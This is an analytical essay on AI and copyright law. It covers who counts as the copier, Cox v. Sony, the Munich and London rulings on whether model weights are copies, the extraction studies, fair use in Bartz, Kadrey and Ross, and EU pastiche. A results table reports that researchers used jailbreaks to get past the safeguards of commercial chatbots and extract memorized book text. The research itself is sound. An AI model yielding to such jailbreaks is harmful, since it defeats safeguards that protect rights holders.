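In *Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court considered a company that streamed broadcast television to subscribers through thousands of tiny antennas, one for each viewer. The majority held that Aereo itself performed the programmes, even though it acted only when a subscriber clicked, because it so closely resembled the cable companies that Congress had brought under the Act in 1976. Justice Scalia, dissenting, would have applied the volition rule and found Aereo not liable on that claim. But he accepted that video-on-demand services are liable for what they send, although they too respond automatically,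 because unlike copy shops, "They choose the content."

An AI company falls somewhere between the shop and the video service. It chose the training collection, and if it had left the picture book out, the notched ear would not have appeared. But nobody at the company picked the fox out of billions of pictures, and the company doesn't list the fox on a menu.

If volition meant choosing the work, neither Cara nor the company would be a direct infringer. There would be no indirect infringer either, because liability for helping someone infringe requires that someone did. Judges are unlikely to accept that result for a poster that plainly copies the book. It makes more sense to ask who caused the protected expression to appear, which depends on the prompt. A user who pastes in the opening of *Harry Potter* and asks for more has done much to cause it, while Cara has done very little.

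### Liability for somebody else's infringement

If a court decides that Cara made the copy, the illustrator can try to hold the company liable under two main US doctrines. Contributory infringement traditionally covered people who knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it, but the Supreme Court sharply narrowed it in March 2026 in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Vicarious liability covers those who can supervise the infringer and who profit directly from the infringement.

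Record labels sent the internet provider Cox notices identifying subscribers who were sharing songs illegally, and complained that it kept repeat offenders connected to collect their monthly fees. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion in 2019. An appeals court threw out the award but agreed that Cox was a contributory infringer because it kept serving people it knew were infringing. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Thomas wrote that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, for example by promoting it, or tailored the service to infringement, so that it has no substantial lawful use. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had needlessly ruled out other theories of liability.

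General-purpose AI systems have many lawful uses, so copyright owners will rarely be able to show that a company tailored one to infringement. A model fine-tuned solely to produce Minions might be an exception. An inducement claim is more promising where a company has advertised its image generator with pictures of famous characters. Since *Cox*, a claim based on knowledge alone is much harder. In April 2025, before that decision, Judge Stein allowed newspapers to pursue such a claim against OpenAI and Microsoft, which alleged that the companies knew or had reason to know that users were infringing.

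*Cox* did not change vicarious liability. An AI company that screens prompts and outputs has more control over its users than an internet provider does, so the supervision requirement may be easy to meet. The financial requirement is harder to meet because most subscribers pay the same fee whatever they generate, and the appeals court in *Cox* rejected vicarious liability for a similar reason. Copyright owners therefore have a strong incentive to argue that the AI company itself made the copy.

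### The case for holding the provider directly liable

The Munich court that ruled against Suno in July 2026 gave unusually full reasons for treating the company as the copier. According to Conventus Law, GEMA prompted Suno with only the lyrics, title and a style tag for each of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". It gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm, yet Suno's output reproduced the melodies. Lyrics determine where the stresses fall, but a composer can set the same words to different music, so the court concluded that the melodies came from the model.

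In the court's view, a user who types such an open-ended prompt merely triggers a copy that Suno makes, since Suno chose the training data, designed the model and runs the service. The judges rejected the comparison with a recording device. They also refused Suno the EU's protection for hosting companies, which covers material that users store, not a company's own content. gunnercooke's *AI in the sights* reports that the same chamber had reasoned similarly in November 2025 in a case about ChatGPT and song lyrics, where it held OpenAI responsible rather than the users because they had entered only simple prompts.

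A practical argument points the same way. The company can check its training collection and filter what comes out, while Cara can do neither.

Suno replied that GEMA had provoked the results. GEMA had entered 338 prompts containing full lyrics and repeated each one between 4 and 176 times. The court answered that repeating a prompt does not steer the model, because the input and the probabilities stay the same. That is right, and a melody that matches note by note is good evidence of where it came from. But someone who runs a prompt 176 times and keeps the closest match has made a selection that an ordinary user would not. The judges rejected one of GEMA's claims for this reason, holding that Suno did not make the songs available at a time of the user's choosing if getting one took that many attempts.

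*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on the user's volition: who started the process, how specific the prompt was, and how much of the work the prompt already contained. It relies on a 2004 US ruling that a defendant is not directly liable for "mere ownership of a machine used by others to make illegal copies". That is a good answer when a user pastes in chapters of a novel, but a poor one for Cara. The Munich reasoning also leaves room for it. Conventus Law notes that a provider whose system infringes only in response to steering prompts would fall outside the finding of direct liability, though lawyers will presumably argue over what counts as steering.

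The EU's highest court may soon address providers' liability too. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complains that Google's chatbot Gemini reused its online articles to answer users' questions. The publisher relies on a special EU right for press publishers that is closely related to copyright. The Court had not ruled by early December 2026, but one of its advocates general, Szpunar (2026), has given non-binding advice in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*. In his view, the chatbot may infringe if it gets round a barrier such as a paywall to fetch an article, or if its answer reuses the article's way of telling the story so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone would still be free to repeat the facts.

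The publisher's own example is weak. One of its sites reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, writes that Gemini's summary added a special pool, 25 by 15 metres, that the article never mentioned. Szpunar did not think this summary was likely to infringe, and the invented pool does not seem to copy anyone's expression.

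Advocate General Szpunar's position on responsibility is stricter than US law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), its press release on the opinion, explains that the provider is responsible for infringing uses if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. After *Cox*, failing to act against infringing users does not by itself make a US company a contributory infringer. If the Court follows Szpunar, the same failure could make a company liable in Europe.

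### Memorization and extraction

The illustrator's broader claim, that the model is itself a copy, depends on what its weights contain. If they contain her drawings, the company would need a defence for the model even if nobody ever asked it for a fox, and anyone who downloaded the weights would be making another copy. Courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, and *The New York Times* has asked for this in its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

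A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding procedure picks one. Some procedures pick at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers. Others, such as always picking the most likely token, give the same answer every time.

Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain memorization with an example in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. When they gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", it assigned very high probability to each token that comes next in the first *Harry Potter* book. English grammar allows many other ways to finish the sentence, so these high probabilities must come from training. A model has memorized a passage when it assigns such high probability to each next token throughout the passage. Extraction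 means deliberately prompting a model to output a memorized passage.

Earlier extraction studies mostly recovered fragments, but more recent ones have recovered whole books from some models. The table combines experiments by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues on Llama, whose weights anyone can download, with *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, a January 2026 study in which Ahmed and colleagues tested commercial systems available at the time. For the commercial systems, the percentage is the share of the book recovered in long, nearly word-for-word passages.

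| Model | Book | How the researchers prompted it | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | A short snippet from the opening | Nearly all 304 pages, a 99.2% match |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | The first sentence | Hundreds of pages, nearly verbatim |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | The first few sentences | New text in a similar voice |
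| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | With a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats safeguards) | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | No jailbreak | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | No jailbreak | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | With a jailbreak | 4.0%, after which it refused to go on |

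Chance does not explain these results. The researchers measured how likely a model was to produce passages it could not have seen, such as those from sequels published after its training, and found probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶. A passage that appears even once in a thousand attempts is therefore overwhelming evidence of memorization.

Whether a model has memorized one book is weak evidence of whether it has memorized another. Developers also trained Llama on *Sandman Slim*, and the model named its hero without help, but the text it wrote was not the book's. Two earlier Llama models of similar size had memorized much less of *Harry Potter*. Failing to extract a book also doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorized it, because a better method may later succeed. Testing is slow as well. Cooper and colleagues used more than a year of computing time on graphics processors to test about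 0.1 per cent of Books3, a collection of roughly 200,000 pirated ebooks that was only a small part of Llama's training data. No company could confidently tell an author that its model had memorized none of their work.

### Munich and London

Two European courts ruled on whether weights are a copy within a week of each other in November 2025, and reached opposite results.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered Stable Diffusion, which Stability had trained partly on Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the training for lack of evidence that it took place in the UK. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the UK. British law treats electronic storage as copying, and in an earlier case a memory chip had counted as an infringing copy while it held the data. But the judge found that the weights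 had never held Getty's pictures. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) quotes her comparison of a training collection of about 220 terabytes with model weights of 3.44 gigabytes. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case about the lyrics of well-known German songs, the Munich Regional Court found two acts of reproduction, one in the model and one in the answer to the user (Meese 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). EU law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", and the court held that probabilities in the weights are one such form. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a request as simple as one for the chorus of "Atemlos" was enough to prove that the model contained the lyrics. The judgment is under appeal.

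The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because of how Stability had made it, not because the weights stored its photographs. GEMA named particular songs and showed that they appeared in the output. The size comparison in the London case proves that a model cannot store most of its training collection, but a model 64,000 times smaller than the collection could still store a few thousand pictures very accurately. Suno later made a similar argument in Munich, saying that its parameters could not hold even 1 per cent of the training data, and the court replied that GEMA was claiming only six songs.

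The court also went further with Suno than it had with OpenAI. Because audio models discard detail by design, it no longer required the model to contain the complete work. It compared the weights to an MP3, which keeps only what a listener can hear, and held that a copy need not play back reliably. One matching output per song was enough evidence. This broad definition gives copyright owners a reason to repeat prompts until an output matches.

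*Like Company* probably won't settle the matter for Europe. Szpunar advises the Court to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google trained on the publisher's articles. He gives his views on them anyway, but calls some of those views provisional.

### When a work is easy to extract

No US court has decided whether a model is a copy of a work it has memorized. The statute defines copies as material objects in which a work is "fixed". The work must be stable enough for people to perceive, reproduce or otherwise communicate it from the object for more than a moment, directly or with a machine's help. Lemley and Cooper point out that the definition of "fixed" also requires the author's permission, so that, read literally, no unauthorised copy could ever infringe. Courts ignore that requirement, which shows that judges cannot settle the question by reading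 the statute literally.

Lemley and Cooper predict that US courts will ask how easily the work can be extracted from the model. Microsoft Word is one extreme. It contains every letter of *Harry Potter* but not the book, since you would have to type the book in to get it out. A compressed music file is the other extreme, because it looks nothing like the song but reproduces it every time it is played. Llama 3.1 70B resembles the music file for the first *Harry Potter* book, because prompting it with a few words reliably produces the rest, and Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find a copy there. *Sandman Slim* is closer to the Word example, and on current evidence the model contains no copy of it in any legal sense.

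The hard cases for Lemley and Cooper are works that appear only once in hundreds or thousands of tries. If a model produces a passage once in a thousand attempts, they doubt that it is storing the other 999 answers, and so they doubt that it is storing the passage. They think it holds ingredients that occasionally combine into the work. They concede that there are other ways to see it, since the memorized passage may still be thousands of times more likely than any other particular answer. Some procedures that always pursue the most likely sequence will then find the passage every time, even though it rarely appears when the model picks tokens at random. "Straightforward to extract" therefore means different things to a casual user and a laboratory.

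This test also gives an odd result when technology improves. Researchers could devise a better extraction method next year, and a set of weights that held no copy today would count as holding one, although not a single number in it had changed. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer depends on the model, the work and the state of extraction research. They call it unsatisfying as policy and think it the likeliest reading of current law. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases, but had no clients as of July 2026.)

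### Keeping memorization apart from copyright

Haviv and colleagues object to treating memorization as copying. They argue that a file containing a work's information is a copy only if people can retrieve the work from it. An encrypted PDF contains everything the original does, but if nobody has the key it is arguably not a copy. Ordinary software can open a PDF, but extracting a book from a model takes a researcher who already knows what to look for. One team got passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting with passages from the book, and Getty's lawyers got its watermark by imitating the exact wording of its captions. Haviv and colleagues compare this to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The scan carries information about what the person saw, but nobody would say the person's head contains a copy of the picture. Haviv and colleagues want researchers to test outputs for protected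 expression instead of using memorization as a stand-in for infringement.

Other critics of the Munich approach share this intuition. Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar at the University of Sussex, says a model "does not contain any copies as such" and likens it to someone who reads a book in one country and recites it in another. In *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, Guadamuz (2026) worries that courts will otherwise treat the copying done in training as part of every later use of the model. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post for a copyright blog, suggests that a copy exists only if someone can perceive the work through normal use of the medium.

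Lemley and Cooper answer the brain-scan comparison by pointing out that a separate program, trained on other pictures, turns the scan into an image and fills in the gaps. In extraction, the model writes the text itself without a second program, and a few words of prompt cannot supply 300 pages. They are right about this, because a prompt affects whether the model outputs the memorized text but doesn't explain how the model came to contain it.

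The encrypted PDF is a better argument, because it concerns what the law should count as a copy and not what the weights contain. It is also close to Drassinower's argument about purely technical copies. Lemley and Cooper sympathise with it as policy but doubt that it is US law, since courts have generally rejected the idea that a copy must communicate with someone, and the statute covers objects from which a work can be "reproduced" even if nobody ever sees it. They would prefer Congress to delete "reproduced", so that copyright covered infringing outputs but not the model. However, they fear that lobbyists would make the Act worse if Congress reopened it. Even without an amendment, they say, a court could excuse a copy in a model as fair use, or treat it as too trivial to count if users cannot practically get at it, although no court has yet applied that second doctrine to a model.

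## Fair use and other defences, where the technology can count

A court that finds copying in a model's training, its weights or its output still has to consider the defendant's defences. The main one in the United States is fair use, which depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. AI may change either, so its use can matter here even though it makes no difference that an image model drew the fox when a judge compares Cara's poster with the illustrator's book. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a dispute over copied software code, the Supreme Court said that how the four fair use factors apply can depend on "significant changes in technology". Judges can therefore take account of what AI does without a special statute.

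The defendant has to prove fair use. Courts usually treat market effect as the most important factor, and they consider what would happen to the owner's market if many people did what the defendant did. That could count against Cara more than Ana, who drew her fox in pencil. Both posters serve the same purpose as a licensed poster of the fox, so neither woman has much of a defence. But far more people can type a prompt than can draw like Ana, so Cara's way of copying threatens the illustrator's sales more. A court could accept that argument under the existing statute, but nobody seems to have tested it, and the leading rulings so far concern AI training.

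### Two rulings on training

Two judges of the federal court for northern California ruled within two days of each other in June 2025. Judge William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), in which three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites. It had also bought printed books, torn off the bindings and scanned the pages. Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in which thirteen authors, mostly well-known novelists, sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate collections known as "shadow libraries" and training its Llama models on them.

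| Factor | *Bartz*, on the copies used for training | *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | For Anthropic: highly transformative | For Meta: highly transformative |
| Nature of the work | For the authors: the books are expressive | For the authors, for the same reason |
| Amount taken | For Anthropic: whole books, but training called for them | For Meta, for the same reason |
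| Effect on the market | For Anthropic: new competing works are not a harm that copyright recognises | For Meta, but only because the authors had no evidence of dilution |

A use is transformative when its purpose or character differs from that of the original. Both judges thought training easily qualified, because the companies copied novels to build software that drafts emails, translates and writes code, whereas people buy novels to read them. The second factor helped the authors but seldom decides a case. Copying a whole book normally counts against a defendant under the third factor, but courts compare the amount taken with what the purpose requires. One of Meta's experts explained that books are especially useful for training because they are "long but consistent", which helps a model handle long passages.

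Judge Alsup assessed each set of Anthropic's copies separately. He found that the training copies were fair use. So were the scans of purchased books, because, as ArentFox Schiff's *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright* explains, each digital copy replaced a printed one. The pirated books that Anthropic kept in a permanent central library were not fair use, even if it might later train on some of them. Judge Chhabria, however, judged Meta's similar downloads by their eventual purpose, which was training, and found them lawful.

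Neither case involved much copying in the outputs. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books, and Judge Alsup remarked that they would have had a different case if it had. In the tests before Judge Chhabria, Llama produced no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book. The later extraction experiments would have given J.K. Rowling much better evidence than the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey, whose novel *Sandman Slim* Llama failed to reproduce.

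Both judges also refused to count as harm the fees that the authors might have earned by licensing their books for training. Counting them would be circular, because an owner loses a possible fee whenever a court finds a use fair. If lost fees always counted, no defendant could win on the fourth factor.

### Schoolchildren and market dilution

The judges disagreed about competition. The writers who sued in *Bartz* complained that Anthropic's models would lead to a flood of rival works. Judge Alsup replied that this was like complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce an explosion of competing works, which is not a harm that concerns the Copyright Act. *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes another passage, in which he observed that everyone reads texts and then writes new ones. He wrote that readers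 may have to pay to get hold of a book, but not each time they draw on it later.

Two days later, Judge Chhabria called this an "inapt analogy". He said teaching children to write is "not remotely like" building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He proposed a theory called market dilution, under which AI outputs can harm the market for a training work by competing with it in large numbers, even if none of them copies its protected expression. He thought Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep its readers, but lesser-known biographies of Johnson might not, and typical romance and spy novels were also at risk. Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors revenge* quotes his worry that AI books could stop "the next Agatha Christie" from selling enough to keep writing.

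Each judge can claim to be neutral, in one of the senses that Craig distinguishes. Judge Alsup applied one rule to every learner, human or machine. Judge Chhabria looked at results, and concluded that a rule that was harmless for children would be harmful when one company's product could produce more writing than all of them. *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, from the Copyright Alliance, a trade body for copyright owners, also criticises the schoolchildren comparison, pointing to AI's speed, scale and capacity to memorize. The comparison is right in one respect, since no author has ever been able to use copyright to stop pupils from becoming rivals. But the pupils make no copies of the books, while the company copied all of them, and a school that photocopied whole novels for its writing classes would need a defence too.

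Judge Chhabria's theory did not help the authors in front of him. They had not mentioned dilution in their complaint, and Meta had data showing that the release of Llama left their sales unchanged. He wrote that plaintiffs with better records would often win. The evidence would be demanding. According to Mass Law Blog, future plaintiffs must show that the defendant's own model can and will produce full-length works in the same genre, that these reach the market at scale, and that readers choose them instead. A novelist whose sales fall by a tenth will find it hard to show that one company's model caused it, when several rival models are available and tastes change anyway. (The next section takes up the evidence that AI imitations displace human artists.)

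### Does dilution bypass substantial similarity?

The US Copyright Office had endorsed dilution a month before either ruling, in a pre-publication report on AI training dated May 2025. The Office acknowledged that the theory was untested but argued that the statute refers to the "effect" of a use on the market without limiting the kind of effect. It reasoned that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones the model was trained on. It also thought that outputs imitating an author's style could cause market harm, although copyright does not protect style as such.

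Critics object to that last point. Matthew Sag, a law professor who has long defended copying for computational analysis, writes in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026) that copyright "protects expression, not markets from competition". He would count an output as a harm only if it substitutes for the protected expression in the original. Suppose a model draws ten thousand foxes in raincoats, none of them close to the illustrator's. She could not sue over any one of those pictures, but under the dilution theory she could rely on all of them together to show that training on her book was unfair. The substantial similarity test leaves ideas, genres and styles free to use, whereas dilution would let owners charge for them when a model is trained.

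Sag also points out that Judge Chhabria's remarks on dilution were dicta, comments that did not decide the case and so are not binding. Some precedent supports the critics. When the Second Circuit upheld Google's scanning of library books in 2015, it accepted that an author might sometimes lose a sale because a search gave a reader the historical fact they wanted, but it generally discounted such losses because copyright does not protect facts.

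The reply is that under the dilution theory anyone may still make and sell the ten thousand foxes. But the developer has copied a whole book, which is infringement unless the developer has a defence, and the fourth factor concerns the effect of that copying. Judge Chhabria thought earlier cases gave little guidance on this. Legal Newsline quotes him as saying that no other use "has anything near the potential to flood the market" the way training does.

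The reply is right about which act is unlawful, but it doesn't solve the problem of causation. A model trained on everything except the illustrator's book would draw foxes almost as well. Her book contributes almost nothing to the volume of competing images, so the dilution argument works only if the court considers all the unlicensed works together. Courts can do this, since they already consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. But she would then recover for competition that her own drawings hardly caused. Dilution makes more sense for a model fine-tuned on one artist, like the one built from Hollie Mengert's 32 illustrations, because the link between the copied works and the competing ones is direct.

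### A search engine trained on headnotes

The first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use came on September 29, 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The case concerned a search engine built by a start-up, Ross Intelligence, that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions instead of generating text. Nobody owns copyright in the opinions, but editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, write headnotes, which are short summaries of each opinion's points of law. A contractor for Ross wrote about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with relevant and irrelevant passages, and used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. The trial judge found that for 2,243 headnotes no reasonable juror could deny copying.

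The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Thomson Reuters. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that despite the talk of innovation this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose in order to compete directly with Thomson Reuters. Ross advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched to Ross.

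The court noted that Ross's system was not generative, because it returned existing passages and wrote nothing new. That makes it easier to distinguish from ChatGPT. Even so, Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues that AI companies have reason for concern. One reason may be that competition counted against Ross even though the answers it showed users contained no headnotes and infringed nothing.

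This gives Judge Chhabria some support, but less than it first appears. Ross was trying to replace the service whose material it had copied, and the harm was clear without adding up the effects of thousands of works in a genre. The closest generative equivalent is a chatbot that trains on a newspaper and then answers questions that readers used to take to the paper. A model that trains on novels and mostly helps people write emails is much less similar.

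On licences, the Ross case also went against the California rulings. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, counted harm to a potential market for AI training data in his February 2025 decision, and Ballard Spahr (2025) quotes him as holding that it did not matter whether Thomson Reuters itself had used the data that way. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects to the appeal ruling on another ground, the merger doctrine. When there are only a few ways to express an idea, copyright does not protect the expression, since protecting it would give the copyright owner control of the idea. A one-sentence summary of a legal rule may well fall under this doctrine. If this objection is right, Ross should have won before the court reached fair use.

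### The briefs in the OpenAI litigation

Judge Stein in New York, who let authors' claims about ChatGPT's summaries go forward in 2025, now has to rule on fair use in the combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. On September 1, 2026, the US Justice Department urged the court to find that training language models is fair use. It did so in a statement of interest, a brief the government may submit in a case it is not a party to. The judge is free to ignore it. In *Scoop*, an Axios article, Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported that the filing surprised key agencies.

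*United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) summarises the department's arguments. The department calls training "exceedingly transformative" and dilution "deeply flawed", for two reasons. First, in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court considered only the specific use at issue when it held that a magazine's use of a Warhol portrait based on a photograph was not transformative. The department argues that courts should likewise analyse training and outputs as separate uses, and so leave outputs out of the assessment of training. Second, it argues, as Sag does, that a work in the same genre is not a substitute in the relevant sense.

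The separation argument is weaker than it looks. A company trains a model to produce outputs, and the department itself relies on useful outputs, such as edited emails and translations, to show that training is transformative. If the benefits of those outputs count under the first factor, it is hard to see why their effects on the market should not count under the fourth.

The rest of the statement argues from the national interest. The department says that AI matters to national security and prosperity, and that licence fees would leave training to the largest companies. It warns that paid licensing would put US firms "at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). Judge Chhabria had already dismissed a similar argument, writing that if the companies need books as much as they say, they will find a way to pay. His own account of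 the facts suggests that this may be difficult. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences, then found that publishers generally did not hold the training rights. Authors held those rights, and no organisation licensed them collectively. Sag adds that licensing cannot cover the trillions of words that a leading model needs.

The Copyright Alliance filed an opposing brief in October 2026. The Alliance argues that training is not transformative, and that even if it were, that would not settle the question of fair use. It reads *Warhol* the other way, as having undermined the older decisions that AI companies rely on, and distinguishes those decisions one by one, including the Google book-scanning case and others on image search and reverse engineering. It also argues that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against fair use.

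On market harm it emphasises licences, listing deals such as Amazon's with *The New York Times* and those the major record labels have made with the AI music company Klay. The argument has a better chance in New York than it had in California. In 1994 the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Stein, held that Texaco could not freely photocopy journal articles for its scientists, partly because a workable system for buying permission existed. The court avoided the circularity problem by counting only lost fees in markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Under that approach, the answer may differ by type of work. Lost fees are easy to show for recorded music, because three record companies can sign contracts for a large share of it. Blogs are written by millions of people, and there is no sign that a licensing market for their work is about to appear.

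### Would excusing training be an exception for AI?

In *Unfair Learning* (2026), David Atkinson, a research fellow at Georgetown's law school, argues that a finding of fair use would itself give AI a special privilege, because each argument for excusing AI training applies at least as well to people. A person also turns what she reads into something new, remembers less of it word for word than a model does, and cannot write hundreds of novels a minute. So if a company may download any book to train a model, he argues, anyone should be allowed to download any book to read, and hardly anybody would have to pay for one. In a shorter essay, *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?*, Atkinson writes that society can excuse both AI and humans, only humans, or neither, and he would excuse neither.

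The argument works well against the claim that models deserve a defence because they learn as people do. When people copy to learn or enjoy, courts hold them liable. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled against a woman who had downloaded more than 1,300 songs and said she was sampling them before deciding what to buy.

The objection from technology neutrality works less well against the claim that companies copy for analysis. On that view, the copying is fair because nobody reads the copies for what the authors expressed, whether a person or a machine does the analysis. A scholar who scans ten thousand Victorian and modern novels to track how often characters blush has the same defence, but a company that shows the scanned pages to its users does not. Atkinson objects that this rewards AI for being less like a human, and that the people who run the companies profit from the books' expression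 even if the software doesn't enjoy it. But the defence also covers the human scholar, so it does not depend on being unlike a human. Memorization does weaken it, because a model that reproduces a novel conveys what the author expressed.

Atkinson also leaves out a fourth choice, close to what Judge Alsup did, which is to let anyone analyse or learn from a book as long as they obtain it lawfully first. That rule treats Anthropic the same as a student who downloads a pirated textbook. Atkinson's charge of an exception for AI seems fair for *Kadrey*, however. Judge Chhabria excused Meta because of what it was training, while an aspiring novelist who downloaded the same pirated books to study how to write would probably have infringed.

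Atkinson plays down the public benefit of general-purpose models by saying that they have not produced breakthroughs such as new mathematical proofs. This supporting point is out of date, because AI systems proved several long-standing conjectures during 2026. Public benefit can count in favour of a use, so courts may now give it more weight.

### Pastiche in the European Union

EU law has no general fair use defence. It has specific exceptions, including some for training and one for caricature, parody or pastiche. The Court of Justice of the European Union defined pastiche on April 14, 2026, in a dispute that had lasted more than two decades. According to Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue*, the producers of Sabrina Setlur's 1997 hip-hop track "Nur mir" looped a two-second sample from Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall".

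Simkins' *Kraftwerk revisited* (2026) sets out the test for pastiche. A pastiche evokes one or more existing works, is noticeably different from them, and uses their characteristic protected elements, possibly by sampling, to engage in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with them. The dialogue can be a tribute, an open imitation of style, humour or criticism, but AIPPI's *Pelham II* notes that concealed imitation and plagiarism do not qualify. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Court made the assessment objective, so it is enough that someone who knows the earlier work would recognise the pastiche, even if the user did not intend one.

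None of these conditions depends on how someone made the work. A picture of the illustrator's fox as an exhausted commuter, with its lantern dimmed and raincoat creased, might well qualify, whether a user generated it with an image model or Ana drew it. Cara's, Ana's and Ben's posters would all fail because their foxes are too close to the original and nothing about them signals a comment on it.

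Dropping the intent requirement is especially important for AI. Cara could not have meant to respond to a book she had never seen, and under a subjective test that alone would have denied the pastiche defence to any user in her position. *From Sampling to Generative AI*, a comment on the judgment, suggests that the ruling may have far-reaching effects on AI outputs.

The method could still matter in two ways. A national court might decide that a "dialogue" needs a person who makes creative choices, which would exclude outputs from very short prompts. EU law also allows all these exceptions only if the use does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the owner's interests. A service that produces millions of recognisable variations on a living artist's characters might threaten that artist's sales, while one sampled track hardly threatens Kraftwerk's. A court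 could take that difference into account without any rule that mentions AI.

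## Arguments for and against a special infringement rule for AI

A US court can consider the scale of AI use when it weighs fair use, but only after the owner has shown that someone copied protected expression. Suppose Cara now asks the image model for a badger on a bicycle in the same illustrator's style. The picture has the illustrator's ink line, soft colours and slanting rain, but the picture book contains no badger or bicycle. Under the ordinary test, the picture probably doesn't infringe, because it copies the illustrator's style and not the expression in any particular drawing.

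People who want a special rule for AI mostly have pictures like the badger in mind. Under their rule, the picture would infringe because a machine drew it, even though Ana could legally draw the same badger in pencil and sell it.

### Cheap imitation

One argument for the rule is that copyright's lack of protection for style used to do artists little harm, because a convincing imitator needed years of practice and still had to make each picture by hand. The first part of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes complaints from many creators that an AI system can quickly produce a virtually unlimited supply of work in the manner of a named artist. One commenter reported that in November 2023 the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation of McKernan's style.

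The argument about scale could apply to people as well as machines. González Salmerón (2025), in *Can Copyright Survive AI?*, suggests that copyright might need rethinking for people too if someone could read a thousand books a day and write hundreds of bestsellers. Some people now come closer to that than anyone used to. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, cite an author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a single year and sold roughly 50,000 copies.

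The best reply is Bracha (2024), *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production*. Bracha starts from the problem copyright exists to solve, which is that writing a novel is expensive and copying it is cheap, so a copyist can undercut the author. He tests whether imitation of style creates the same problem by supposing that the illustrator and the model both got her style for nothing. The model would still make the next picture far more cheaply than she could. Its advantage therefore comes mainly from producing new work cheaply, and AI has that advantage in many other occupations too.

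This explains why the badger picture is cheap, but not why anyone wants one that looks like this illustrator's work. Her years of drawing created that demand, and a model that imitates her benefits from it. This argument is strongest for a model fine-tuned on one artist, like the one a Reddit user built from Hollie Mengert's illustrations, because nobody would build it if her style were worthless. But human imitators have always benefited from other people's popularity in the same way, and copyright law has allowed it.

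### How much of an artist's value is in the style

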